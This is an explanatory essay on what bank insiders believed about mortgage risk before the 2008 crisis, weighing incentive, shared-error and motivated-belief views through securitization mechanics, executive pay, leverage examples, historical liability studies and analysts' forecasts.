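# Bank insiders' beliefs and personal stakes before the 2008 financial crisis

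## Mortgage securitization, bankers' pay and the crash

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 began with falling house prices and mortgage defaults in the United States and grew into the worst crisis since the Great Depression. In the years before it, banks and other lenders had turned home loans, many of them to people with poor credit records, into securities and sold them to investors around the world. When borrowers stopped paying, the securities lost value, and several of the largest American financial firms failed or needed a rescue.

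Economists have argued since the 2008 crash about what bank insiders knew. Some of the evidence comes from insiders' own finances. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) found that staff who worked on mortgage securities bought more housing for themselves during the boom. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) found that bank chief executives kept large shareholdings that then collapsed in value. Interpreting this behavior requires understanding how the mortgage business worked and how it rewarded the people in it. The question of what insiders' investments reveal about their beliefs also applies to AI laboratories, which develop the most capable AI models, because their staff hold large equity stakes in their employers.

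### From a home loan to a security

Securitization means pooling loans and selling investors securities that pay out from the borrowers' repayments. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann, 2008) follows one pool through the whole process. The pool held 3,949 subprime loans (loans to borrowers with a poor credit history) with a total balance of $881 million. New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender in the United States, made the loans in the second quarter of 2006.

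The average loan in the pool was about $223,000. By value, 88 percent of the lending carried an adjustable interest rate, usually fixed for the first two years and tied to market rates after that. For a simple loan of this kind with average terms, the monthly payment would rise by 14 percent after two years and by another 12 percent six months later, even if market rates did not change. Ashcraft and Schuermann think that lenders probably expected the borrower to refinance, replacing the old loan with a new one before the higher payments began, a plan that depended on the house gaining value.

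New Century sold the loans. A lender of this type earned fees from the borrower and a profit on resale. It might sell loans with a balance of $100 million for $102 million. A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs bought these loans and sold them to a trust, a legal shell set up only to hold them. The trust paid for them by issuing securities to investors. This arrangement protected investors if New Century or Goldman Sachs went bankrupt. It also protected New Century and Goldman Sachs from losses on the loans, provided that New Century had described the loans truthfully. A separate company, Ocwen, collected the monthly payments for an annual fee of 0.5% of the balance. The credit rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's graded the securities. In this market, the bank arranging the deal paid for the grades, not the investors who relied on them.

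The trust did not issue one uniform security. It issued tranches, slices with a fixed order of priority. Losses fall on the lowest tranche until nothing is left of it, then on the next one up, and so on. Investors in the lower tranches accept this in return for more interest. Grouped into layers, the New Century deal looked like this:

| Layer | Share of the pool | Standard & Poor's rating | Initial interest above the benchmark rate |
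|---|---|---|---|
| Senior (5 tranches) | 79.35% ($699 million) | AAA | 0.07 to 0.24 points |
| Mezzanine (9 tranches) | 17.55% ($155 million) | AA+ to BBB- | 0.30 to 2.05 points |
| Lower mezzanine (2 tranches) | 1.70% ($15 million) | BB+ and BB | 2.50 points |
| Equity, or first-loss | 1.40% ($12 million) | None | Surplus interest |

Suppose defaults cost this pool 5 percent of its value, about $44 million, after counting the surplus interest that absorbs the earliest losses. The equity layer, both lower mezzanine tranches and the bottom tranche of the layer above would lose all their value. The next tranche up, rated BBB, would lose nearly nine-tenths of its value, and investors in the higher tranches would still be paid in full. A AAA investor in this deal therefore had little to fear from a bad year in one city, but could lose money if house prices fell so widely that losses exceeded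 a fifth of the pool.

Income also arrived before losses. By August 2007, a month after the rating agencies downgraded the deal's junior tranches, the equity layer had received $16.1 million in surplus interest on a face value of $12.3 million. Ashcraft and Schuermann caution that this was not necessarily a profit, because the holders had probably paid more than face value.

Sell-side firms issue and sell securities, as Goldman Sachs did in this deal. Buy-side firms invest in them, and included hedge funds, insurers and the asset managers who invest for pension funds. Cheng and colleagues studied the homes of securitization agents from both sides. These agents were mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, who issued, traded or bought mortgage securities and whose job included valuing the tranches.

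The riskier, lower-rated tranches were hard to sell individually, so banks pooled tranches from many deals into collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which issued new tranches against them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, describes CDOs as the engine of the mortgage supply chain. About 80 percent of the new tranches received high ratings, according to *Origins of the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the agency that insures American bank deposits. The designers of CDOs assumed that some of the underlying tranches would keep paying even if others failed, but the tranches failed together.

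Banks passed much of the mortgage risk to others and kept some of it themselves. Ashcraft and Schuermann report that securities issued against subprime loans rose from 46 percent of new subprime lending in 2001 to 75 percent in 2006. But the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that the firms arranging CDOs kept more and more of the senior tranches. Those holdings later brought several of the firms close to failure.

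### How bank executives earned their money

Fahlenbrach and Stulz collected pay data on the chief executives of 95 large American banks, including investment banks, for 2006, the last full year before the crisis. Average total pay was $7.8 million, well above the median of $2.5 million, because a minority of very large packages raised the average. Salary was a small, steady part of total pay, at about $750,000 for the typical chief executive.

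The cash bonus was an additional reward for the year's results. It averaged 2.8 times salary, though the median was only 0.9 times. A bonus can be very large when the bank does well but cannot fall below zero when it loses money, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz accept that this can encourage risks that serve neither shareholders nor the safety of the bank. Among the four best-paid executives below the chief, cash bonuses averaged 3.2 times salary at these banks, against 1.1 times at companies outside finance. Securitization agents, who held less senior positions, also received large bonuses in the boom years.

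The rest of the pay was restricted shares and stock options in the bank. An executive cannot sell restricted shares until they vest, either on a set date or in stages over several years, and usually forfeits them by leaving early. A stock option is the right to buy a share later, once the option has vested, at a price fixed when it is granted. If that price is $50 and the share rises to $80, the option is worth $30 to its holder; if the share falls to $20, the holder does not use it. About 40 percent of the chief executives' annual bonus for 2006 came as stock that would not vest for years.

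An executive's equity stake is the value of all the shares and options he or she holds in the employer. It builds up over a career and can be much larger than a single year's pay, but it can also lose value suddenly. Executives can cash out through cash bonuses or sales of vested shares, and they keep that money even if the firm later collapses. Two executives with the same total pay may therefore have very different amounts to lose.

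The banks' leverage and their shareholders' limited liability shaped these rewards. Leverage means buying assets largely with borrowed money, which magnifies gains and losses on the owners' funds. A firm that buys $100 of assets with $10 of its own money and $90 of debt loses its entire $10 if the assets fall by 10 percent. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, so further losses fall on lenders, or on taxpayers if the government steps in. Fahlenbrach and Stulz therefore compare an indebted bank's shares to an option on its assets, with an open-ended gain and a capped loss.

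### Boom, bust and rescue

Cheng and colleagues date the housing cycle using the Case-Shiller indices, which track home prices in American cities. Across 20 metropolitan areas, prices rose by 100 percent from 2000 to 2006 and then fell by over 30 percent through 2011. Prices in Los Angeles swung more widely, rising by over 170 percent and then falling by over 40 percent. In New York they rose by over 110 percent and then fell by over 20 percent. The size of the fall depends somewhat on the measure. Federal Reserve History's *The Great Recession and Its Aftermath* reports that prices nationally fell by over a fifth between early 2007 and mid-2011.

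A household that bought in 2000 and kept its house through the boom and crash could still come out ahead, since a price that doubles and then falls by a third is still a third above where it started. Those who bought late in the boom lost money. Cheng and colleagues therefore treat 2004 to 2006, when prices rose fastest, as the bubble period in which a buyer's judgement mattered.

National house prices peaked in mid-2006. Borrowers who had planned to refinance could not, and defaults climbed. New Century filed for bankruptcy on April 2, 2007. According to the FDIC, rating agencies downgraded mortgage securities and similar products more than 8,000 times that year, about eight times as often as in 2006. Banks and investment funds had been financing their holdings with very short loans, often overnight, secured on these securities. In the summer of 2007, lenders began refusing to accept them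 as collateral. The five big investment banks had leverage ratios as high as 40 that year, and at 40 a 2.5 percent fall in asset values wipes out all of the owners' money.

In lecture slides, Bernanke (2012), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, dated the main failures and rescues of 2008 as follows:

- March 16: Bear Stearns, an investment bank, accepted a forced sale. JPMorgan Chase bought it with the help of a $30 billion loan from the Federal Reserve.
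- September 7: the government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two giant companies that bought and securitized much of the country's mortgage lending.
- September 15: Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and Bank of America announced that it would buy Merrill Lynch.
- September 16: the Federal Reserve made an emergency loan to AIG, an insurance group.
- September 25: regulators closed Washington Mutual, a mortgage lender and savings bank, and JPMorgan Chase took it over.
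- October 3: Wells Fargo announced that it would buy Wachovia.

Of the 95 banks in Fahlenbrach and Stulz's data, 77 survived to the end of that year.

### Three questions, three views

People arguing about the crash tend to conflate what insiders believed, whether that belief was reasonable given the information they had, and whether their pay caused it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A trader might sincerely expect house prices to hold even though the loan data on his desk gave him good reason to doubt it. Another might make the same mistake as most forecasters and collect an enormous bonus, without the bonus having caused the mistake. Cheng and colleagues examine only what securitization agents believed. They acknowledge that someone who used all the available information rationally might still have missed the bubble, and that their tests cannot show why the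 agents were unaware of it, if they were.

The subject of the belief also matters, because a manager could think that one pool of subprime loans was bad and still expect house prices across the country to keep rising.

There are three competing views of bank insiders before the crash. The incentives view is that they understood the risks and took them because others would bear much of the loss. The shared-error view is that they sincerely shared the mistaken optimism of investors and the public. The motivated-belief view is that they were sincere, but their pay, careers and colleagues made them more optimistic.

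Evidence that bankers were truly optimistic would therefore weaken the incentives view. It would not help decide between the shared-error and motivated-belief views, because the optimism is real under both and they differ over its cause.

### Why researchers look at what bankers did

What bankers said after the crisis is poor evidence of what they believed before it. They had reason to profess surprise, because it gave them an excuse and because admitting that they had known could help someone suing them. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission warned in its conclusions that some people "with a stake in the status quo" might suggest that nobody could have foreseen the crisis. Even honest witnesses can misremember what they believed, because knowing the outcome changes how people remember earlier events.

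Researchers therefore look for revealed belief, a belief inferred from what people do with their own money. Home purchases are useful evidence because a home usually makes up a large part of a household's wealth, which gives the buyer a strong reason to find out whether prices are about to fall, and because no employer pays a bonus for buying one. A manager at a mortgage bank who in 2005 expected a crash might still have packaged loans because her job rewarded it, but her job would have given her no reason to buy a second house. If she bought one, that is evidence that she did not expect a crash.

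Studying a manager's own house purchases separates her belief about housing from the rewards for acting against it at work. But it cannot rule out that her pay influenced that belief, because years of good bonuses may have helped persuade her that housing was safe. People also buy houses to live in and to show off, and a manager with a large bonus can afford one whatever she expects prices to do. A study of this kind therefore needs a comparison group with similar incomes and no special knowledge of mortgages.

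Cheng and colleagues consider people's shares in their own employer a less reliable guide to their beliefs than their homes, since loyalty can keep them from selling shares. Many companies also require executives to hold a minimum amount of stock, typically worth three to five times base salary, so a chief executive freely chooses only how much to hold above that minimum.

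## The view that bankers knew the risks and were paid to take them

On the incentives view, bankers knowingly took risks whose cost would fall largely on others. This could be true even if they didn't want their firms to fail and didn't know when house prices would start to drop.

In a 2009 Wall Street Journal article, the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, compared executives' pay to a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, "you become richer than Croesus ever imagined"; if it lands tails, you leave with a golden parachute and are still richer than Croesus. He argued that people with those payoffs want to make big bets. Fahlenbrach and Stulz quote Blinder and dispute his argument, but they agree that it was a prominent explanation of the crisis and shaped the pay reforms that followed.

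In 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned that pay like this attracts managers to tail risks, which bring in a little extra income in most years and cause severe losses in rare ones. Investors judge managers on recent results, so the extra income looks like skill until the losses come. A AAA tranche of a subprime deal fits this description, because it paid a little extra interest and was exposed to a nationwide fall in house prices.

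Critics of bankers' pay blame short-term rewards, stock options and borrowed money. A reform that removes one of these incentives can leave the others in place.

### Short-term rewards and stock options

Bebchuk (2012), a Harvard law professor, told the Senate banking committee that standard pay arrangements had let executives cash out large sums based on short-term results. To address this, Bebchuk (2009) had proposed that companies hold each bonus in an account for several years and reduce it if the reasons for paying it no longer held up.

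Shares can have the same effect if the executive is free to sell them. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (Bhagat and Bolton, 2010) illustrates this with a trading strategy that has six equally likely results each year. Five are gains of $500 million each and the sixth is a loss of $5 billion, so the strategy loses about $417 million a year on average. Only the bank's executives know this. Investors, relying on the bank's disclosures, believe the sixth result is a loss of only $1 billion, which would make the strategy gain $250 million a year on average.

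The chief executive in this example owns 100 million shares that she can sell at any time. After a good year the share price rises by, say, $3, and she sells $200 million worth. The chance of three good years in a row is 58 percent. When the $5 billion loss arrives, shareholders who kept their shares lose money. The chief executive's remaining shares also lose much of their value, but she may already have received more from her sales than she loses.

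This explanation works only if executives knew more than the market. Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue, against critics of the Wall Street bonus culture, that an efficient market would lower a bank's share price as soon as the bank adopted a strategy that sacrificed the long run. If investors understood the odds, an executive with a large shareholding would therefore lose money at once. Fahlenbrach and Stulz accept that this argument fails if the market misprices the bank. Executives might then have expanded the subprime business because they feared that investors would punish slow growth and that they would lose their jobs as a result.

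Stock options add a different incentive, because their holder can profit from volatility even when it hurts the shareholders. Suppose a company with no debt has shares worth 100 and makes a bet that adds 2 with 90 percent probability and loses 25 with 10 percent probability. The shareholders lose 0.7 on average. Someone with options to buy those shares at 100 gains 2 if the bet succeeds and loses nothing if it fails, an average gain of 1.8.

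The strength of this incentive depends on what else the executive holds. An option to buy a share for $20 when it trades at $80 rises and falls in value almost exactly as the share does, so its holder has little more reason to gamble than a shareholder has. Fahlenbrach and Stulz add that an executive with a large shareholding may be more cautious than other shareholders would like, in which case some options would bring their interests closer together.

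### How borrowing turns a losing bet into a good one

Bebchuk and Spamann (2010) argue in *Regulating Bankers' Pay* that executives have a reason to take bad risks when their bank has borrowed heavily, even if they have no options or annual bonus and hold only ordinary shares that they cannot sell for years.

Suppose a bank with assets of 100, debt of 95 and equity of 5 can take the same bet. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no interest and that the assets stay at 100 if the bank declines.

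| | No bet | Bet succeeds (90%) | Bet fails (10%) | Average with the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 102 | 75 | 99.3 |
| Creditors receive | 95 | 95 | 75 | 93 |
| Shareholders keep | 5 | 7 | 0 | 6.3 |

The bet still loses 0.7 on average, but it raises the shareholders' expected equity from 5 to 6.3. Their gain of 1.3 comes from the creditors, whose expected loss is 2, a transfer that economists call risk shifting. If the bet fails, the bank's losses exceed its equity by 20, and limited liability means the shareholders do not have to pay the difference.

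Bebchuk and Spamann describe bank executives' share-based pay as a highly levered bet on the value of the bank's assets. The executives share in any gains to ordinary shareholders. But as Bebchuk wrote in the Taipei Times (2010), they are insulated from the losses their choices could impose on bondholders, depositors, the government as guarantor of deposits, and preferred shareholders, who have a prior claim to a fixed dividend.

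Many executives held shares in a holding company that owned the bank rather than in the bank itself, as Bebchuk and Spamann (2009) noted in an earlier version of the paper. A holding company that borrows on its own account adds a second layer of leverage. If the holding company in the example had financed 2 of its 5 of bank equity with debt, the bet would raise the value of its shares from 3 to an average of 4.5. That 50 percent increase compares with 26 percent for a shareholder who owned the bank directly.

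Making executives hold their shares for longer does not solve this problem, because long-term shareholders want the bet too. Bebchuk therefore proposes tying pay to the value of everything that investors have put into the bank, including its debt. An executive who owned the same percentage of the bank's shares and debt would turn the bet down, because it lowers their total value from 100 to 99.3. More equity would also work, since the shareholders in this example stop gaining from the bet once equity exceeds 18 percent of assets. Bhagat and Bolton also want banks to fund themselves with considerably more equity, because shares motivate executives less as their value nears zero.

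The argument is weakest in what it assumes about creditors. If they expected the bet, they would demand a promised repayment of about 97.2 instead of 95 to cover the risk. Shareholders would then average a payoff of only 4.3 and bear the whole loss of 0.7. Risk shifting therefore works only if creditors cannot see the risk, cannot raise their price in time, or expect someone else to pay.

Insured depositors fit that description, because the government repays them if the bank fails. But investment banks such as Lehman Brothers borrowed mainly in the markets, and their lenders must have either expected a rescue or misjudged the danger. If they misjudged it, the incentives view of the bankers depends on an honest mistake by their lenders. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also point out that a bank can lose business if its risks are visible, because derivatives customers generally insist on a bank with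 a high credit rating.

### Why the banker's other wealth matters

The averages in the table are a good guide for a shareholder with a small part of his savings in the bank. A banker who owns all the equity has to consider what failure would do to his whole fortune. Economists often represent his caution with logarithmic utility, under which doubling a person's wealth adds as much satisfaction as halving it takes away. If his wealth outside the bank is *w*, he takes the bet when

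0.9 ln(*w* + 7) + 0.1 ln(*w*) > ln(*w* + 5).

With outside wealth of 0.1, taking the bet scores 1.53 and refusing it scores 1.63, so the banker refuses. Failure would cut his fortune from 5.1 to 0.1. With outside wealth of 5, taking the bet scores 2.40 and refusing it scores 2.30, so he accepts. His shares and his knowledge of the odds are the same in both cases. He starts accepting the bet once his outside wealth reaches about 0.3, only 6 percent of the value of his shares. A banker with twice the relative risk aversion, the standard measure of caution, needs outside wealth of about 2.7 before he accepts.

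Heavy losses on a banker's own shares therefore do not prove that he was ignorant of the risks. The banker with 5 outside the bank knows what could happen when he takes the bet, and one time in ten he loses half of everything he owns. Someone who saw only that loss might easily conclude that he had not understood the danger.

The example also shows that each cash bonus or share sale makes the next bet more attractive, because it adds to the wealth a banker would keep if the bank collapsed. This is why Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann added up how much the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman had cashed out before those firms failed.

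But a shareholder will knowingly risk only so much. If the chance of failure were above 29 percent instead of 10 percent, the bet would reduce the average value of the shares, and even a shareholder indifferent to risk would refuse it. The banker with logarithmic utility and 5 outside the bank would refuse above 21 percent. Leverage can explain why someone with a large shareholding would accept a small chance of disaster, but it can't easily explain why he would keep the shares if he expected the disaster to happen.

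### Selling to investors who knew less

Leverage is most relevant to executives with large shareholdings. The managers who put the deals together earned their money from transactions, so an argument about loan volume fits them better. Levitin and Wachter (2017) describe mortgage lending and securitization as a business in which intermediaries earn more by arranging more and larger loans, whether or not the loans suit the borrowers or repay the investors.

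Levitin, a law professor, and Wachter, a professor of real estate and finance, trace the bubble to a change in who securitized mortgages. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had guaranteed investors against default on the loans they pooled. Banks and lenders issued private-label securities without that guarantee, so investors bore the risk of default and needed good information about the loans. Levitin and Wachter (2012) argue that the intermediaries had this information and exploited investors' lack of it to encourage too much investment in the securities, which raised the intermediaries' profits and enabled borrowers to bid up house prices. In *Why Housing?* (2012), a post on the law blog Credit Slips, Levitin called the result a man-made bubble and rejected irrational exuberance as its cause.

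Replying to readers of the post, he added that no bank could turn subprime loans into AAA securities without also creating BBB-rated ones. A deal was therefore profitable only if the bank could also sell the BBB-rated securities, whose buyers were mainly CDOs.

According to *Systemic Risk Through Securitization* (McCoy, Pavlov and Wachter, 2009), lenders and securitizers who could pass on the risk lowered their standards to compete for market share, and stricter lenders lost their place in the market. Default risk rose, but investors received no higher return for bearing it. On this account, a manager could think the loans were getting worse and still see no profitable way to stop.

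*The Subprime Crisis*, a post on the blog Bet On It, raises an objection from economic theory. Investors knew that they could not check how carefully lenders had screened borrowers, and that a lender with no stake in the loans had little reason to be careful. Textbook models imply that investors in that position stay away, so the market should have remained small, but it boomed.

Despite this objection, bankers could still have exploited investors, but only if investors badly underestimated how much they did not know, perhaps because they trusted the ratings or had seen house prices rise for years. Many of these investors were professionals, including the buy-side managers whom Cheng and colleagues studied. If specialists on the buying side could sincerely make that mistake, it is harder to assume that those on the selling side did not.

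The arranging firms kept more and more of the senior CDO tranches, which is also hard to reconcile with this argument. They had little reason to do so if they were passing bad securities to customers. Risk shifting explains it better, since a senior tranche pays a small steady income and carries a small risk of a large loss that falls partly on creditors. Alternatively, the bankers may simply have thought the tranches were safe.

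A reader who had spent a decade as a mortgage banker replied to Levitin's post, recalling that many loan officers knew the loans were junk and reasoned that if Lehman wanted them, that was Lehman's problem. The reader also thought few people had grasped the extent of the bubble. This is one anonymous recollection written afterward, but both claims could easily be true.

### What happened when bankers had more to lose

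If limited liability encourages bankers to gamble, those who face larger personal losses should run safer banks. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) tested this in *For Richer, for Poorer* by studying New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected part of a married couple's property from the husband's creditors. The protection applied to newly married couples, so a banker who had married before the law stood to lose more of his household's wealth if his bank failed than one who married after it.

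Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were strongest among the bankers whose liability had fallen most, which makes it less likely that the results merely reflect a general difference between men who married earlier and later.

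A larger comparison comes from the Great Depression, when shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, the owner of a share with a face value of $100 could owe the bank's creditors up to another $100. Some states gave shareholders in the banks they regulated ordinary limited liability instead. *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks across eight pairs of neighboring areas. One area in each pair had double liability and the other had limited liability. Both were in the same Federal Reserve district and had banks of similar size.

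Double liability would change the decision in the worked example. Suppose the banker with outside wealth of 5 had to pay creditors another 5 if the bet failed. He would refuse the bet, because failure would leave him with nothing. A shareholder who cared only about the average would still accept, because 5.8 is more than 5. The rule thus works best on owners who fear ruin. Aldunate and colleagues note that bank managers and directors of the period typically had substantial shareholdings, so the rule applied to the people making the decisions.

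Between 1929 and February 1933, limited liability raised a bank's chance of getting into serious trouble by 8.4 percentage points, from just under 29 percent to 37 percent. The chance of outright failure, meaning that the bank closed for good or another bank took it over, rose by 9.0 points, or more than a third. Most of that increase came from takeovers, which were mostly distress sales. In 84 percent of the deals with usable records, the combined bank wrote down capital.

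Aldunate and colleagues checked whether the states with limited liability just had worse economies by using nationally regulated banks, whose shareholders had double liability in every state. After they subtracted the differences between those banks, the estimated effect on failure was slightly larger, at 9.7 points, but much less certain. If the rule made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, compared with one time in 24 for the simpler comparison. The sample has thousands of banks but only twelve states, and the liability rule varied only between states.

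Earlier research had produced mixed results. Aldunate and colleagues cite Grossman's study of 1892 to 1930, which found more bank failures under limited liability in normal times but fewer during banking crises, and Mitchener's study of 1929 to 1933, which found no significant relationship. Aldunate and colleagues matched banks more closely, which is a reason to give their result more weight, but it does not settle the question. In July 2026 Diao, Golubov and Pandes released a further study, *Limited Liability in Investment Banking and Firms' Access to Capital*.

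These studies make it plausible that bankers in 2008 took more risk than they would have with more to lose. States and the federal government abandoned double liability after 1933, so shareholders of the large banks that failed in 2008 had limited liability. Many depositors had government insurance, so they had little reason to monitor their banks. But the size of the effect may have been different in 2008, because most banks that failed in the Depression were small and rural, while a firm like Lehman Brothers had thousands of employees, traded worldwide and belonged mostly to outside investors.

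The studies also do not show what the bankers believed. In 1928 the banks with limited liability had no more debt and no less cash than their neighbors. Aldunate and colleagues infer that the extra risk was in something less visible, such as loan quality, or that it came later, as weakened banks gambled to recover. The incentives view describes a banker with little to lose who knowingly lends to a bad borrower. But such a banker may also not look closely, or may easily persuade himself that the borrower is good, and either would raise the failure rate too.

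### What the incentives view predicts

How insiders could be expected to handle their own money depends on how much they knew. Under the strongest hypothesis, full awareness, securitization agents knew that a broad housing crash was likely and near. The incentives view can also hold if they knew less.

| What the insider knew | Own home | Shares in the employer | Share sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| A broad crash was likely and near | Sells, rents or puts off buying | Keeps as few as the employer allows | Heavy selling before the fall |
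| A crash was unlikely but could ruin the bank | Buys much as other people do | May keep a large holding if wealthy outside the bank | Takes money out during the boom |
| The loans were bad, but someone else would own them | Buys much as other people do | Depends on how much of the risk the bank has kept | Depends on how much of the risk the bank has kept |

A manager's purchase of a second house in 2005 suggests that she was not fully aware of the danger. It is much weaker evidence against her having seen a one-in-ten chance of disaster, because many sensible people buy houses despite risks of that size.

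Bhagat and Bolton propose looking at executives' gains and losses on their shares over the whole period instead of only at the final loss. If executives knowingly took bad risks at shareholders' expense, they should have made money overall across several years while long-term shareholders lost money, and they should have sold unusually large amounts of stock. If they did not foresee the risk, they should have lost money along with shareholders and traded normally. This test suits the claim that executives exploited their own shareholders better than it suits Bebchuk and Spamann's argument about leverage, in which executives and shareholders want the same gamble and can lose together when it fails.

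## The view that bankers sincerely shared the market's optimism

Bankers and their shareholders could also have lost money together because they made the same mistake, as the shared-error view holds. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) defend this view in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, blaming the crisis on distorted beliefs about house prices rather than distorted incentives.

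Those who hold this view argue that rising prices make almost any mortgage look safe. A borrower who loses his job can sell the house and repay the loan, and if he defaults, the lender can sell the house and recover the money. A lender who expects prices to rise therefore has little reason to check the borrower's income, and an investor who expects the same has little reason to object if the lender doesn't. On this account, optimism was enough to produce the careless lending of 2005 and 2006, without any deception.

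### What analysts wrote during the boom

The best evidence for this view comes from documents that predate the crash. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, read the research that analysts at J.P. Morgan, Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, UBS and Lehman Brothers wrote between 2004 and 2006. They wanted to know which of two things the analysts got wrong, and separated them with a simple formula:

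df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Here *f* is foreclosures, *p* is house prices and *t* is time. The growth in foreclosures depends on how strongly foreclosures respond to prices (df/dp) and on how prices change (dp/dt). An error in the first term means the analyst did not understand the loans, but an analyst who got only the second wrong understood them and misjudged the housing market.

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on a pool of recent subprime loans under five scenarios and gave each one a probability:

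| Scenario | Annual change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

The loss estimates were good. Prices fell somewhat further than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 the forecast loss on comparable deals was about 22 percent. The probabilities look much worse in hindsight. The analysts saw an 80 percent chance that prices would rise at least 5 percent a year, although Foote and colleagues cite the economist Robert Shiller's calculation that prices had risen less than 1 percent a year after inflation since 1890.

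The average loss, weighted by these probabilities, is 6.0 percent, barely more than in the base scenario. A loss of 17.1 percent would use up most of the 20.65 percent cushion below the senior tranches in a deal like New Century's. But the Lehman analysts did not discuss what the meltdown would do.

Analysts at J.P. Morgan also understood the loans. In April 2006 they found that 20 percent of borrowers were behind on their payments in Greeley, Colorado, where house prices had risen by 6 percent since the loans began, compared with 2 percent in Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88 percent. Gerardi and colleagues extended the bank's estimates to a 20 percent fall in prices and got a delinquency rate of 35 percent. The actual rate on similar deals in 2008 was 39 percent.

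The rating agency Standard & Poor's was the exception. In 2005 it modeled a 30 percent price fall for half of a pool and a 10 percent fall for the other half. It predicted losses of 5.8 percent and no harm to any investment-grade tranche. Analysts at one of the five banks ran the same scenario and predicted losses more than twice as large.

*Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster*, another post on Bet On It, asks why analysts who understood so well what a fall in house prices would do were so bad at judging how likely it was. Part of the answer is that they relied on a short and favorable history. Analysts at one bank wrote in December 2005 that a national decline "appears remote", because prices had not fallen year over year since at least 1972. Regional falls had come with deep regional recessions, and few economists expected a recession. Analysts at another of the five banks had already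 objected that this record looked good only before adjusting for inflation, since real prices had fallen many times.

Deborah Lucas, an economist who commented on the paper by Gerardi and colleagues, doubts that these reports reveal what anyone believed. Research reports help banks sell securities, and a report that gave a high probability of a housing crash would have amounted to advising investors to sell. Lucas also points out that investors required little extra interest on risky debt from 2004 to mid-2007, while the amount of such debt grew quickly. She concludes that many investors recognized the danger and deliberately accepted it.

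Her objection weakens the probabilities as evidence of sincere belief, but it does not show that the analysts privately assigned different ones. The banks' own losses are harder to dismiss as salesmanship. By June 2008 Citigroup had lost $42.9 billion on mortgages, UBS $38.2 billion and Merrill Lynch $37.1 billion. Six of the ten firms with the largest losses owned companies that made subprime loans. Bear Stearns executives were also major investors, with their own money, in two of the firm's hedge funds that reported enormous subprime losses in June 2007. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of their wealth they had invested.

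The table of Lehman probabilities is strong evidence only against full awareness. Even if the probabilities were sincere, they don't rule out the incentives view. In the earlier example of a heavily indebted bank, shareholders gained from a bet that failed 10 percent of the time, and the meltdown in the table had a probability of only 5 percent.

### How a known risk drops out of the calculation

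Lehman's analysts knew that prices could fall and wrote down what would follow if they did. Economists have tried to explain how people who know this can still act as if prices will never fall. In *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012) model a market in which both bankers and investors leave an unlikely outcome out of their calculations.

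Suppose a pool of mortgages will pay $100 if house prices rise, $90 if they stall and $60 if they fall nationwide. Investors want securities that pay in full whatever happens. A bank that considered all three outcomes could create only $60 of them. If everyone overlooks the nationwide fall, the bank can create $90, and both the bank and its customers think all of it is safe. The bank does not mean to cheat anyone over the extra $30, because it has overlooked the same outcome as its customers.

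The mistake makes the market bigger, because investors pay full price for the risky $30 they would never knowingly have bought, and more money flows into mortgages. Then bad news, such as a rise in defaults, reminds them of the third outcome. Even if they have not lost anything yet, they no longer have the safe asset they wanted, so they all try to sell at once. Banks that kept some of the securities are losing money too and cannot buy the rest back, so the price drops much more than the news alone would justify.

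Gorton (2008) calls the collapse of 2007 and 2008 essentially a banking panic, set off by fears of losses on subprime mortgages.

In *A Crisis of Beliefs* (2018), Gennaioli and Shleifer explain why people neglect some risks and not others. They argue that people give too much weight to whatever recent news has made more likely. In a simple version,

forecast = rational forecast + θ × (latest change in the rational forecast),

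where θ measures how strongly people overreact. Suppose good news raises the rational forecast of annual price growth from 2 to 4 percent. If θ is 1, people expect 6 percent. Once the news stops improving, the last term disappears and their forecast falls back to 4 percent, even though nothing bad has happened. A boom built on expectations of 6 percent can therefore end without a shock.

This theory fits the Lehman table fairly well. The analysts gave the meltdown a probability of 5 percent but ignored its consequences. However, the theory cannot show that bankers were sincere, because it assumes that they made the same error as their customers.

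### Why safe-looking tranches failed together

Overlooking the possibility of a nationwide fall in house prices did the most damage to securities whose safety depended on defaults being unrelated. In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford show that most structured securities could earn high ratings only if the rating agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of how likely each default was and how much defaults tended to happen together.

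In *Find the Mistake*, Waldmann quotes an example by Robert Pozen that builds on their work. A pool contains 100 mortgages, each of which pays $1 or nothing and has a 5 percent chance of default. Tranche 10 pays $1 unless ten or more mortgages default. If the defaults are independent, it fails only 2.8 percent of the time.

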